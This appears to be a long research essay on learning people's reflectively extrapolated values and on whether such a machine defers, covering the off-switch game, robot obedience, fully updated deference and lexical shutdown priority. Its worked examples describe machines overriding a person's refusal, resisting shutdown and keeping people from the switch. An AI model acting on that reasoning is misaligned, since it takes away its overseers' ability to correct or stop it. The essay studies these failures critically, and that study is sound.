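This format fits poorly if the reward is θ*, because Ann's choices are at best approximately rational for what she wants now. Her remark also has no obvious grounding, because it is about her own desires and not about anything a robot might do. We could map it to futures in which the robot has helped her become someone who practices. The formula could then score the remark, but it would use her present values, including her views about who she should be. The multiplication rule also fails, as it did for her evenings of scrolling, because her remarks, choices and regrets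 all come from the same psychology z.

The format can still handle the first half of the inference, from feedback to z, and can include her wishes about herself. It can't represent values she doesn't yet have, so the machine still needs the extrapolation link.

### Hypothetical questions

A machine can ask people what they would want in circumstances that haven't come up. When it didn't know where Fred thought the diamond was, it couldn't learn from his requests for box A whether he likes diamonds. It could have asked which box he would want if the diamond were in box B. If he says box B, and his answers are as reliable as his requests, the probability that he prefers diamonds rises from 90% to 98.5%, whatever he currently believes about where the diamond is.

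This works because the question changes one fact and leaves Fred's values unchanged. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, consider asking people what they would prefer if one of their beliefs turned out to be false. They think this improves on ordinary feedback, but only partly, because people's existing beliefs can still distort their answers. A man who is certain that a medicine is dangerous might say he would refuse it even if it were safe, because he can't seriously imagine that it is.

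Questions about a changed self are harder. If the machine asks Ann what she would want after ten years of studying music, she has no special access to the answer and can only guess. The wording of the question may also partly shape her answer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that preferences are not basic facts about them. Ann may think of reasons to rest if the machine asks whether she would give up her rest for music, but of reasons to practice if it asks whether she would stop wasting her evenings.

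### Wishes about one's own wishes

Ann's remark expresses a higher-order preference. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a program could learn such preferences and serve them. In a training study, 898 people saw 52 social media posts of news articles and rated how much they actually wanted to read each article and how much they would ideally want to. The researchers then trained models to predict both ratings for 10 of the articles from how inclined each person was to read the other 42 now or save them for later.

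In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants rated the 42 posts. The program then recommended one of the 10 remaining articles to each of them. Depending on the group, this was the article it predicted the person would actually most want to read, the one it predicted she would ideally most want to read, or a random one. Everybody had to read the recommended article, including those who would have declined it. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the actual and ideal predictions picked different articles:

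| Measure | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their best interest at heart (out of 7) | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would pay for the service each month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

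People were less likely to choose the articles that matched their ideals, and enjoyed them less, but felt better for having read them. Ten of the eleven preregistered predictions held.

The program learned the link between behavior and ideals from people who had reported both, so nobody had to assume one. Its predictions were only moderately accurate. The article it ranked first was among a person's own top three at least 55% of the time, compared with 30% for random guessing. The researchers could measure this accuracy by asking people for their ideal preferences in this sense, but nobody can find out θ* by asking.

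The machine can count these answers as evidence about θ* only if it assumes that people would keep such wishes on reflection, and they might not. When the program aimed at people's ideals, it favored personal finance tips over a paternity scandal. People may rate finance tips highly, and say that reading them was time well spent, because they think a sensible person would. Both answers would then reflect the same idea of respectability. The participants also answered just after reading, before they could know whether the advice was useful. And if Ann wishes she practiced only because her parents would approve, she might lose that wish on reflection and still want to use her phone.

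Later papers differ on how to find these wishes. *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that nobody can infer second-order preferences from behavioral data, so a recommender would almost certainly have to ask. The 2023 experiment is a partial exception, since its program predicted people's ideals without asking about them directly. But the program relied on answers from 898 other people, and its inputs were stated inclinations instead of clicks. *Compass* (2026) argues that even asking isn't enough, because people can't state their "reflective preferences" on demand. On this view, people form these preferences gradually by considering how they want to spend their time and attention, and they keep revising them. If so, asking Ann once would capture only an early version of her wish.

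Behavior may express higher-order wishes if people know that a machine is learning from it. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) presents evidence that users adapt their behavior to influence what an algorithm will show them later. Someone might skip gossip that she would enjoy so that her feed doesn't fill up with it. Her choice is then evidence of what she wants to want. But a machine can only infer this if it accounts for what she believes about the algorithm, and otherwise it will infer that gossip bores her.

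### Regret and hindsight

People often judge their choices differently once they see the results. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models, people rate a model's responses, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. If people rate a response before they know its consequences, the model can earn a good rating by raising false hopes. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposed showing evaluators a simulated outcome before they rate a response. The simulation doesn't depend on what the model told the user, so the model gains nothing by exaggerating.

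The experiments tested the idea on a shopping assistant. During training, another language model simulated both the shopper who gave the ratings and the outcomes of the shopper's choices. Afterwards, 200 real people tried the finished assistants in 10 scenarios. Each participant received a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, asked the assistant about the products, decided whether to buy one, and rated the assistant. Those who bought a product then learned whether it met the requirement. Finally, all participants gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product.

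At first, participants rated the two assistants about equally, at 3.74 out of 5 for the one trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the one trained with hindsight. After participants learned the outcomes, the first assistant's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's stayed about the same at 3.71. The regret rate was 64% for the first assistant and 23% for the second. Liang and colleagues also scored how well each decision served the shopper. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. Decisions averaged −0.16 with the first assistant and 0.43 with the second.

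Hindsight therefore corrected people's mistakes about what they were buying, but it couldn't correct mistakes about what to want, because the experiment fixed each person's requirement in advance and the theory behind the method also keeps preferences fixed. A man who buys an 8K television and finds that it is 8K will report no regret, even if a week of thought would have convinced him that he didn't want a television.

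Outside an experiment, regret can also reflect a change in values. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) accounts for this possibility in a measure called reflective endorsement, which is whether a person, given her preferences at the end of a course of events, would still support what happened or would prefer some readily available alternative. The result depends on which moment counts as the end. If Ann gives up music at 30, she might be relieved at 35, sorry at 60 and indifferent at 80.

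A machine that treats any of these verdicts as evidence about θ* assumes that Ann's life has changed her in roughly the way E would. But people also stop regretting things because they get used to them, and may regret a sensible decision because it turned out badly. Suppose a woman turns down a risky investment and is sorry when its price triples. Her regret confirms that she likes money, but it doesn't show that she would accept more risk on reflection.

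### Judging one value wiser than another

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) asked people directly which way values should develop. By their definition, a person considers one value wiser than another in some context if she no longer needs the second once she has learned to choose by the first. The wiser value might clarify what really mattered about the other, or balance it against other things that matter.

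In one study, 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, each chose one of three difficult requests to a chatbot: a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old behave, or someone asks what weapons the rioters of January 6 used. GPT-4 interviewed the participants about how the chatbot should respond. If participants answered with slogans, GPT-4 asked about choices they had made and what they paid attention to when making them. It then summarized each participant's value on a card.

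GPT-4 also wrote short stories in which a fictional person moves from one value to another. Participants read three of these and judged whether the person had become wiser. If a majority thought so, the move became an arrow in a "moral graph", which ended up with 85 values and 100 arrows. To find the wisest values, the researchers used PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages. A value ranks higher for being judged wiser than a highly ranked value than for being judged wiser than a low-ranked one.

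The results seem to reflect some expertise. In 60 interviews, the participant had had an abortion or considered one. The most common value in these interviews was "informed autonomy", which rose to the top of the PageRank results as more judgments came in but slipped slightly under a simple vote count. Almost nine in ten participants said the process represented them well, and a similar share thought their own value had ended up in a fair position.

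A moral graph could serve as a crude extrapolation procedure, although Klingefjord and colleagues don't use it that way. E would start from Ann's current value and follow the arrows until it reached a value with no wiser alternative. This assumes that people can recognize moral progress they haven't made themselves, and that the judgments still hold when chained together. Klingefjord and colleagues found support for single steps and called for more research on longer chains. The arrows also record what a majority thought about a fictional person, and Ann might develop differently.

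A more immediate worry is that GPT-4 wrote each story to make the move look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. Researchers could test this by showing other participants an equally good story for the reverse move. If they approved of that too, the storytelling would have produced the arrow. The graph contained only one small cycle, which suggests that the judgments were consistent, but GPT-4 also chose which moves to propose, so participants had few chances to contradict one another.

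Edelman raises a related objection to CIRL, arguing that a machine that learns from demonstrations will estimate the reward function a person appears to have now. When she grows and revises her beliefs, the machine will fail to predict her behavior. To learn where her values are heading, it would have to observe many instances of such growth, probably more than it ever could. He points out that people learn what others value mainly by talking about reasons, which demonstrations leave out.

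The objection is hard to answer if the machine watches only Ann, who may change her deepest values only a few times in her life. A machine that observed many people, or read their accounts of how they had changed, would have far more examples. But people who have changed are only partway to their extrapolated values, so even a complete collection of these examples would leave out the final changes needed to reach them.

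### Changes of mind after deliberation

The machine could give Ann time to think and see how her values develop, instead of asking her which way they should. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a language model to guide people through a dialogue about how an AI system should act. The paper argues that people rarely have existing preferences about new situations, and form them by reflecting. This has an advantage over hypothetical questions because people do some of the thinking they would otherwise have to imagine.

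Before it can use the result, the machine has to assume that a little reflection points in the same direction as a lot of it. That can fail. After a week of thought, Ann might decide that she should practice. After a year, she might realize that what she missed was playing with other people, and spend her evenings with friends. The result may also depend on who took part in the discussion and which argument came up first. (A machine that guides the discussion could steer it as well, which is a separate problem.)

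The pattern of changes can help show whether deliberation is useful. Suppose 100 people like Ann spend a weekend discussing how they use their evenings, and 30 of them change their minds. If 25 move toward practice and 5 move away from it, the discussion has a clear direction. If 15 move each way, the changes may be random, or people may have good reasons that differ from person to person. The machine would need to know why they changed their minds to tell which.

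So far, few tools support long or deep reflection. *Reflective Computing* (2026) examined 22 systems whose main purpose is to help users reflect. Only 8 help people go beyond describing their experiences, and only 5 are meant for use over long periods. A machine that relied on such tools would mostly learn what people think after reflecting briefly.

### Moral change over centuries

Societies have changed their values over much longer periods than any experiment could cover. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to use this history to predict moral change. They collected 38 gigabytes of text dating from 1221 to 2022 and trained two language models on the text from each of nine centuries, to stand in for people of the time. To compare the models' values, they asked each model moral questions and summarized its answers as scores on 19 dimensions.

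In their prediction task, a program receives the preferences of each century in turn. It scores well if its own values resemble those of later centuries, and the furthest centuries count most. Some programs adopted each century's preferences as they arrived. Others extended the recent trend and adopted the resulting preferences. For example, if approval of a practice fell from 90% to 70% over a century, extending the trend in a straight line gives 50% for the next.

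Whether continuing the trend helped depended on the training method. With RLHF, the best program that continued the trend scored 29.5, compared with 23.3 for the best that didn't. With direct preference optimization, which trains on people's comparisons without first building a separate model of the reward, the best program that continued the trend scored 31.3, slightly below the best that didn't, which had the highest score overall at 31.7. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and far from conclusive.

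The historical models also have problems. Nearly all the text is in English, and the researchers' own tests suggest that the models reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent. Each model started from Llama 3, which Meta had already trained on modern text, so the thirteenth-century model may reflect some twenty-first-century opinions. That would make later values easier to predict from it than from a model trained only on thirteenth-century text.

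Even a perfect model of how values changed in the past would leave open which changes are evidence about extrapolated values. ProgressGym deliberately makes no assumption about which direction of change is better, so a program scores well by matching whatever came next. Some values changed because people thought harder about slavery or punishment, but others changed because of wars, conquests and new ways of making money. To treat history as evidence about θ*, a machine would have to separate the changes that reflection produced from the rest. It would also have to assume that the way a society's values changed over several centuries is a guide to how one person's values would change if they thought for that long.

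### Why nobody can calibrate the link

Builders can often check an ordinary observation model by giving people a goal and watching what they do. Liang and colleagues told participants what to look for in a television, so they knew whether each purchase was a mistake. But nobody can assign Ann her extrapolated values, and nobody has observed anyone's θ*. Researchers therefore can't count how many people whose θ* favors practice say they wish they practiced, so there is no data behind the 0.8 or the 0.3.

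They can count how many people like Ann make the remark. Suppose 60% do. In the notation used here, let p be the share of these people whose θ* favors practice, a the probability of the remark if it does, and b the probability if it doesn't. The count gives one equation,

pa + (1 − p)b = 0.6,

with three unknowns. Very different assumptions satisfy it:

| p | a | b | Share who make the remark | Chance that θ* favors practice, given the remark |
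|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 60% | 47.5% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 60% | 50% |

In the last row, the remark lowers the estimate from 60% to 50%, so it counts as evidence against practice. This could be right if people mostly say such things out of guilt, and those who really care about music just play it.

More kinds of evidence can help if they are independent given θ*. Suppose the machine records three yes-or-no signals for each person: whether she makes the remark, whether she says she would ideally practice, and whether she regrets having stopped. There are eight possible combinations of answers, and their frequencies add up to 1, so the machine has seven independent numbers. If the signals are independent given θ*, there are also seven unknowns, which are p and two probabilities for each signal. The machine can usually solve for all seven,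 although the solution doesn't identify which of the two groups is which.

But the signals aren't independent given θ*, since they all come from z. Even if the calculation gave a clean result, it would only show that some hidden variable sorts these people into two groups. Nothing in their answers identifies that variable as θ*. It could be whether reflection would lead them to music, or whether they like to sound hardworking.

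A better check is to predict something researchers can observe, such as what people endorse after real deliberation. They could record the remarks of a large group of people who scroll in the evenings, then give a randomly chosen half of them a month of information, discussion and time to think. The other half would go on as usual, to show how many people change their minds anyway. Among people who make the remark, the first machine predicts that 80% will favor practice on reflection, and the second predicts 53%. If 78% of those who deliberated endorse practice after the month, and far fewer of the others do, the first machine's assumptions look better. About 370 people are enough to estimate a share of 60% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence.

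This calibrates the link between a remark and the result of a month's deliberation, but the link between that result and θ* is still assumed. Suppose the machine now gives an 80% chance that Ann's θ* favors practice, and she endorses practice after her month. If people endorse practice after a month with probability 0.9 when θ* favors it and 0.4 when it doesn't, the estimate rises to 90%. But the 0.9 and 0.4 are assumptions, as the original 0.8 and 0.3 were.

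Builders could repeat the experiment over a week, a month, a year and ten years. If the machine's predictions stay accurate and people's views settle as they think for longer, builders have some reason to expect the pattern to continue over periods too long to test, such as a thousand years. However, people's views might also settle because they are tired of the subject or have organized their lives around their first answer.

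The parts of extrapolation that correct factual errors are easier to test. A machine can predict what Ann would want if she knew some fact, tell her the fact, and see whether its prediction was right. Kazeev and Phan recommend judging AI systems' factual accuracy by standards that don't depend on anyone's approval, such as forecasting scores. No such standard exists for the values someone would reach by growing wiser, unless the definition of E provides one. Even then, the machine can only check whether it predicted E's output correctly, not whether E was a good choice.

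These checks are most useful for finding mistakes. If a machine predicts that most people like Ann would come to favor practice, but these people still prefer their phones after a year of serious thought, its builders should suspect the extrapolation link. The builders could reply that a year wasn't long enough, unless they had said before the experiment how much deliberation should be enough.

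## Deciding what to do when the person objects

A machine that pursues Ann's extrapolated values will sometimes plan things she doesn't want. Suppose it watches her scroll for one evening and proposes setting aside the next for music practice, and she says no. The machine can treat her refusal as final, or weigh it with its other evidence about θ*. The main argument that it would defer to her comes from a small model called the off-switch game.

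### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot that could take an action worth U to a human, where only the human knows U. The robot can act without giving her a chance to stop it, switch itself off (worth 0), or tell her its plan and wait for her to either allow the action or switch it off.

A rational human allows the action if U is at least 0 and blocks it otherwise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is then never worse than the other two moves, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an example from Russell. An assistant, Rob, is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel, and considers every value of U from −40 to 60 equally likely. Booking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first,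 Alice approves with 60% probability, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

Rob gains by asking because Alice's decision depends on U. Lightning could also switch a robot off, but it strikes as often when the action is good as when it is bad, so the robot has no reason to leave itself exposed. A human who makes mistakes falls somewhere between the two. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting over the better of the other moves is

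Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(correction).

Here π(U) is the probability that she allows the action and π′(U) is its slope. The first term is large if the robot is uncertain and her approval depends strongly on U. The second term is what the robot would lose if her corrections, meaning decisions that go against its best guess, were random. A robot that is certain of U has σ = 0, so it waits for her only if she never makes a mistake.

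*The Off-Switch Game* derives this formula for one kind of belief. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any belief and any pattern of mistakes, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

### Ann's practice session

No published source appears to apply the off-switch game to extrapolated values, so the following calculation is new. Acting means scheduling practice, which is worth +1 if it fits the hidden reward and −1 if it doesn't. Doing nothing is worth 0. If the machine asks, Ann refuses exactly when she is inclined to scroll. After Ann spends one evening scrolling, the machine assigns a probability of 0.75 to her having that inclination. It still assumes that she would favor practice on reflection with probability 0.6 if she is inclined to scroll and 0.95 if she isn't.

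Suppose first that the reward is her present inclination. Scheduling practice without asking is then worth 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. If the machine asks, practice goes ahead only when she is inclined to practice, so asking is worth 0.25 × 1 = 0.25.

Now let the reward be θ*. The machine assigns a probability of 0.6875 that, on reflection, she would favor practice, so scheduling it is worth 0.6875 − 0.3125 = 0.375. If the machine asks, she agrees with probability 0.25. When she agrees, practice fits θ* with probability 0.95 and is worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225.

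| Move | Value if the reward is her present inclination | Value if the reward is θ* |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule practice without asking | −0.5 | 0.375 |
| Ask, and let her decide | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

So a machine that serves her present inclination asks her, and a machine that serves θ* overrides her.

The two moves differ only when she would have refused. If she would have agreed, practice goes ahead either way. Therefore

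value of acting − value of deferring = P(block) × E[U | block],

and acting beats deferring whenever the expected value of the action, given that she blocks it, is above zero. For Ann, that value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and 0.75 × 0.2 gives the difference of 0.15 between the two figures in the table. In the original game, a rational human blocks only actions with a negative U, so E[U | block] can't be positive.

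Ann's refusal is evidence about θ*. On these assumptions, she refuses with probability 0.96 if practice would go against her extrapolated values and 0.65 if it would fit them. Her refusal therefore lowers the probability that she would favor practice on reflection from 0.69 to 0.6, which is still above one half.

If the machine had assumed 0.3 instead of 0.6, the expected value given a refusal would be −0.4, and the machine would defer to Ann. Whether she has the final say therefore depends on a number that the machine can't infer from her choices.

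### If people would want to be obeyed

On reflection, Ann might care more about running her own life than about how she spends any particular evening. She could think for a thousand years, conclude that practice is better than scrolling, and still object to a machine that forces her to practice. Her extrapolated values can include how others treat her, so a correct θ* would then count the override itself as a harm.

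Suppose θ* includes a penalty c for doing something she would have blocked. Scheduling practice is now worth 0.375 − 0.75c, while deferring is still worth 0.225, so the machine defers if c is above 0.2. A machine serving θ* therefore need not override her whenever she objects. Many people resent being managed for their own good, and they might still resent it however wise they became.

But the machine's reason to defer is now part of θ*, so the machine has to estimate it along with the rest. Suppose Ann's true c is 0.3, but the machine assigns equal probability to 0.3 and 0. The expected value of c is then 0.15, so the machine overrides her. Ann could say that she wants to make the final decision, but her statement would come from her present psychology, so the machine would treat it as more evidence about θ*.

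The cost c also has to rise with the stakes. If the decision concerned a medical treatment worth +10 or −10 with the same probabilities, c would have to exceed 2. People probably mind being overruled more in serious matters, but c would have to grow as fast as the expected benefit. We also most want the machine to defer when it is wrong about θ*, and then it may well be wrong about c too.

### A refusal as a misleading signal

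Neth shows that the original result can fail if Alice makes even rare mistakes. Suppose Rob now considers every value of the hotel from −10 to 90 equally likely. Booking it is worth 40 on average, and asking Alice is worth 40.5 if her answer always matches her preference. If her answer is wrong with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob does better to book without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. If he were more confident that she would like the hotel, an even smaller error rate would lead him to skip asking.

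Rob might mishear Alice, or she might be lying, deceiving herself or answering strategically. Idealizing the reward adds a much larger source of error. Judged by θ*, Ann gives the wrong answer 65% of the time when practice would be good for her. Rob can't correct this error by asking again, because Ann will refuse again for the same reason.

Builders could try to make the machine ignore the possibility of misleading answers. Neth doubts this would be practical, because an assistant needs an accurate picture of human psychology for much of its work. It would also make the extrapolation pointless, because a machine that took Ann's answers as perfect evidence of θ* would conclude that she already wants what she would want on reflection.

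Neth also separates deferring from learning. With an error rate of 2%, Rob would be willing to hear Alice's answer, since he loses nothing by hearing it, but he would book the hotel whatever she said. Ann's machine is in the same position. If it could hear her answer and then decide for itself, it would schedule practice after a yes, when practice is worth 0.9 on average, and also after a no, when it is worth 0.2. Asking her would not be a safeguard, because her answer would not change what the machine does. Asking is worth 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.375, the same as not asking.

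Some machines might even choose not to listen. I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never hurts applies to agents that maximize expected utility and are certain to update their beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid evidence that could mislead it. Neth argues that any physical machine should allow for some chance of updating wrongly, and that this can make it rational to turn down free information. A machine that has to approximate a thousand years of reflection has more reason than most to doubt that it will draw the right conclusion from what Ann tells it.

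Neth accepts that not deferring when Alice is probably mistaken looks reasonable if Rob's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare builders from having to specify people's preferences correctly in advance, and they now have to specify the prior correctly instead, along with the extrapolation link in the case of θ*. The stakes are highest when nobody can undo the action. In another of Russell's examples, a machine has a plan to stop climate change that would turn the sky permanently orange. If the machine were confident enough in the plan, it would carry it out without asking.

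### When a robot should disobey

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders from a human. She knows θ but sometimes gives an order that isn't the best one for θ. The robot can follow each order blindly, or it can estimate θ from all her orders so far and do what is best under that estimate.

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the human is rational. When the human is noisily rational, a robot that uses its estimate of θ does better than an obedient one, but only by sometimes disobeying her. It obeys less as it learns, until it follows her orders only when they are the best ones. The less rational she is, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn from her.

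All this assumes that the robot's model is right. In simulations where the model left out some of the things the human cared about, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than if it had followed orders. For example, suppose that Ann refuses to practice because the neighbors have a new baby. A robot whose model covers only music and relaxation will conclude that she refused because of her phone. In simulations where the model included irrelevant things, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still did well in the end.

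When θ is θ*, Ann counts as rational only if she always chooses what she would favor on reflection. Hardly anyone does, so the theorem implies that the best machine disobeys nearly everybody at least some of the time. The danger of a missing feature also grows, because Ann might come to care about something on reflection that neither she nor the builders have thought of yet. Milli and colleagues recommend including too many features rather than too few, but nobody can list the features that a thousand years of thought would add.

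They also describe a way for the robot to notice that its model is missing features. It obeys the first ten orders regardless, and checks whether an estimate of θ based on a single order would usually have led it to follow that order. If not, some orders make no sense under any θ the robot can represent, and it should go on obeying. In simulations, a robot that used this test did better when features were missing and no worse when they weren't. Ann's machine could run a similar test on its model of her present psychology z, checking whether any psychology it can represent makes her refusals likely. That might reveal that the model leaves out the baby, but it wouldn't reveal a mistake in the extrapolation link, because her choices can't test that link.

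A person may also look less rational than she is. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers someone who has to choose between two options she can't compare. She may choose one today and the other next week, and a machine that assumes she can always rank her options will treat the change as an error. If Ann can't compare music and rest, her changing answers would give the machine a reason to discount everything she says about them. Benavoli and colleagues would let the machine represent incomplete preferences, so that it could describe her as unable to compare the two.

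Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now builders should make them err on the side of obedience.

### When the machine knows something she doesn't

A machine can have a reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person if it has information that she lacks. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, an assistant writes code to delete files on a computer that runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system. Only the human knows the version, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy code for version 1.0 or modern code for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

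| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human should allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The human can then infer from the question that the code is modern.

The paper proves that in such games there is an optimal plan in which the assistant always defers if it has no useful information beyond what the human has, and one in which it never defers if the human has no useful information beyond what the assistant has. When each has useful information the other lacks, giving the human more information doesn't necessarily make the assistant defer more. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks if the human knows only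 the first digit of the version number, but it sometimes acts without asking if she knows the whole number.

The machine may know more than Ann does about her extrapolated values. If it had a complete record of her psychology at the base time and could run E, by the second result it would never need to ask her. If the record were less complete, Ann might still know things that the machine doesn't, such as how she felt when she gave up lessons. By analogy with the three versions, helping her understand herself better might not give her more control, though it would be good for other reasons.

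These results assume that both players pursue the same payoff. The paper warns that this payoff may not capture everything the human prefers, so a plan that maximizes it by avoiding shutdown may be bad for her. If Ann refuses because of what she wants now, she and the machine are pursuing different payoffs from the start.

### Fully updated deference

The off-switch game lasts one round, and the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn from those sources, and then decide whether to act. Yudkowsky's argument about fully updated deference starts from this possibility. Astral Codex Ten explains it with an example in which a machine thinks people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer lunges for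 the switch. Suppose a world where the machine makes the right item at full capacity is worth 1, and a world where it makes the wrong item is worth 0.

1. The machine concludes that blue paperclips were wrong and gives each of the other two candidates a probability of 50%.
2. If it picks one of them, or makes half of each, it can expect 0.5.
3. If it lets the programmer switch it off, people will pursue what they really want. They may be less efficient, but if they achieve 70% of what the machine could, shutdown is worth 0.7. Up to this point, the machine should accept shutdown.
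4. The machine can also keep people away from the switch, find out which item they want, and then make it. If it has a 95% chance of getting the answer right, this is worth 0.95, so it resists.
5. Once it has learned all it can from people, their decisions no longer tell it anything new. It pursues its final estimate and has no further reason to defer. Any uncertainty that remains is uncertainty it can't reduce, so it acts on the average.

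The machine can become a problem before it reaches the fifth step. If it can predict that it will one day have no use for the switch, it already has a reason to protect itself.

This matters because the final estimate may be wrong. Suppose people don't want paperclips or staples at all, and the machine's rule for learning from them can't represent this. The machine will still learn their favorite color and fill the universe with paperclips of that color. Carey (2017) makes the same point in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, with formal scenarios in which a programmer's error in the parameterized reward function removes the machine's incentive to follow shutdown commands.

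Yudkowsky argues that the obvious repair, making the machine believe it can't learn what people want by watching them, also removes its reason to defer. The machine accepts shutdown in the third step because it expects people to pursue the right goal, whichever that is. If they do, their behavior reveals the goal. If they would behave the same way whichever goal was right, and that behavior would be acceptable in every case, the machine could probably find something even better that is also always acceptable.

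A commenter made the more promising point that people who switch a machine off usually fix it and restart it instead of going back to working by hand, so shutdown might be worth much more than 0.7. If it were worth 0.97, the machine in the example would accept it. This helps less with extrapolated values, because Ann might switch the machine off to replace it with one that leaves her evenings alone. The replacement would be worse by the first machine's estimate of θ*.

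Russell disagreed with Yudkowsky's conclusion and maintained that the machine would let people switch it off, for the reasons in the original game, since it would start from a weak prior and converge only gradually. He also rejected the complaint that assistance games merely replace the problem of writing down human values with that of writing down a rule for learning them. He argued that if someone asks for the square root of a trillion-digit number, an algorithm proven to work is real progress. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning values is progress, but replied that people couldn't stop the machine if the rule were wrong, and still couldn't if it were perfect, though the machine would then do the right thing.

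The argument has more force when the goal is θ*. Suppose the machine has watched Ann long enough to be certain that she is inclined to scroll. If the reward is her present inclination, scheduling practice is worth −1, so the machine doesn't propose it and the conflict ends. If the reward is θ*, scheduling practice is worth 0.2 and deferring is worth 0, so the machine overrides her every evening. Learning about Ann then makes the conflict permanent, even if the machine is right about what Yudkowsky calls its ideal target, the utility function that its rule assigns to the actual world.

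### Shah's replies

Rohin Shah doesn't think refusing shutdown is a fault in itself. If an angry toddler wishes his parents were dead, the parents who care most about him won't kill themselves. A machine that correctly understands what is good for us should likewise ignore some of our orders.

*The Off-Switch Game* also discusses a toddler, who is riding to preschool alone in a self-driving car. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible for the car to show him a big red off switch, because his capacity to reason is limited. They add that this argument clearly wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability. But extrapolation makes it apply to every adult, including Ann, whose capacity to reason is very limited compared with that of someone who has had a thousand years to think.

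The toddler analogy also leaves out how parents know they are right. They were once children themselves, and they have seen other angry children grow up and be glad their parents were alive, but nobody has seen anyone reach θ*. Most parents also answer to relatives, teachers and courts, who can step in when a parent is wrong about what is good for a child.

Shah's second reply addresses the fear that the machine will end up maximizing a fixed reward. He thinks people fear this because they expect the reward to be wrong, but a machine in an assistance game would take great care to get it right. A superintelligent machine might have billions of years ahead of it, and a thousand years is only a millionth of a billion years. It would therefore be worth spending a thousand years to learn a single bit about the reward if there were more than a one-in-a-million chance that this would double the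 value of the future.

Ann's machine also has a strong reason to learn more. If it knew θ*, it would schedule practice only when practice fits, which is worth 0.6875 on average, compared with 0.375 for scheduling it now. It should therefore give up as much as 0.3125 to learn θ*. But it can't learn whether the assumed 0.6 is right by watching more of her evenings. And a machine can postpone its plans while it learns and still prevent anyone from switching it off.

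Shah's reply excludes cases where the observation model or the set of possible rewards is wrong, and he accepts that this is a serious limitation. He concedes that assistance games might have very narrow safety margins, because a slightly wrong observation model could lead to a slightly wrong reward, and then to a catastrophe. He agreed with another researcher that the margins are even narrower if people can't switch the machine off. But he isn't sure how easily such a catastrophe could happen, because the machine would have to overlook a great deal of evidence that people don't want to be murdered.

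That evidence concerns what people want now, but it is probably also evidence about their extrapolated values, since few people would decide on reflection that they wanted to be murdered. The protection is weaker for values that reflection might change, and those values are the reason to build a machine that extrapolates. Shah suggests that researchers should ideally use a capable AI system to work out a good observation model while they can still switch the system off.

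### Making deference a separate rule

Builders who don't want Ann's control to depend on θ* can write it into the machine's preferences directly. Benavoli and colleagues propose giving lexical priority to the shutdown instruction, so the machine first compares options by whether they obey it and uses everything else only to break ties. We can apply the same rule to Ann's refusals by scoring each option as a pair, with obedience first and expected value under θ* second. After she says no, scheduling practice scores (0, 0.2) and leaving her alone scores (1, 0), so the machine leaves her alone. It would do so even if the 0.2 were a million, whereas a large enough benefit would outweigh an ordinary override cost, which is finite.

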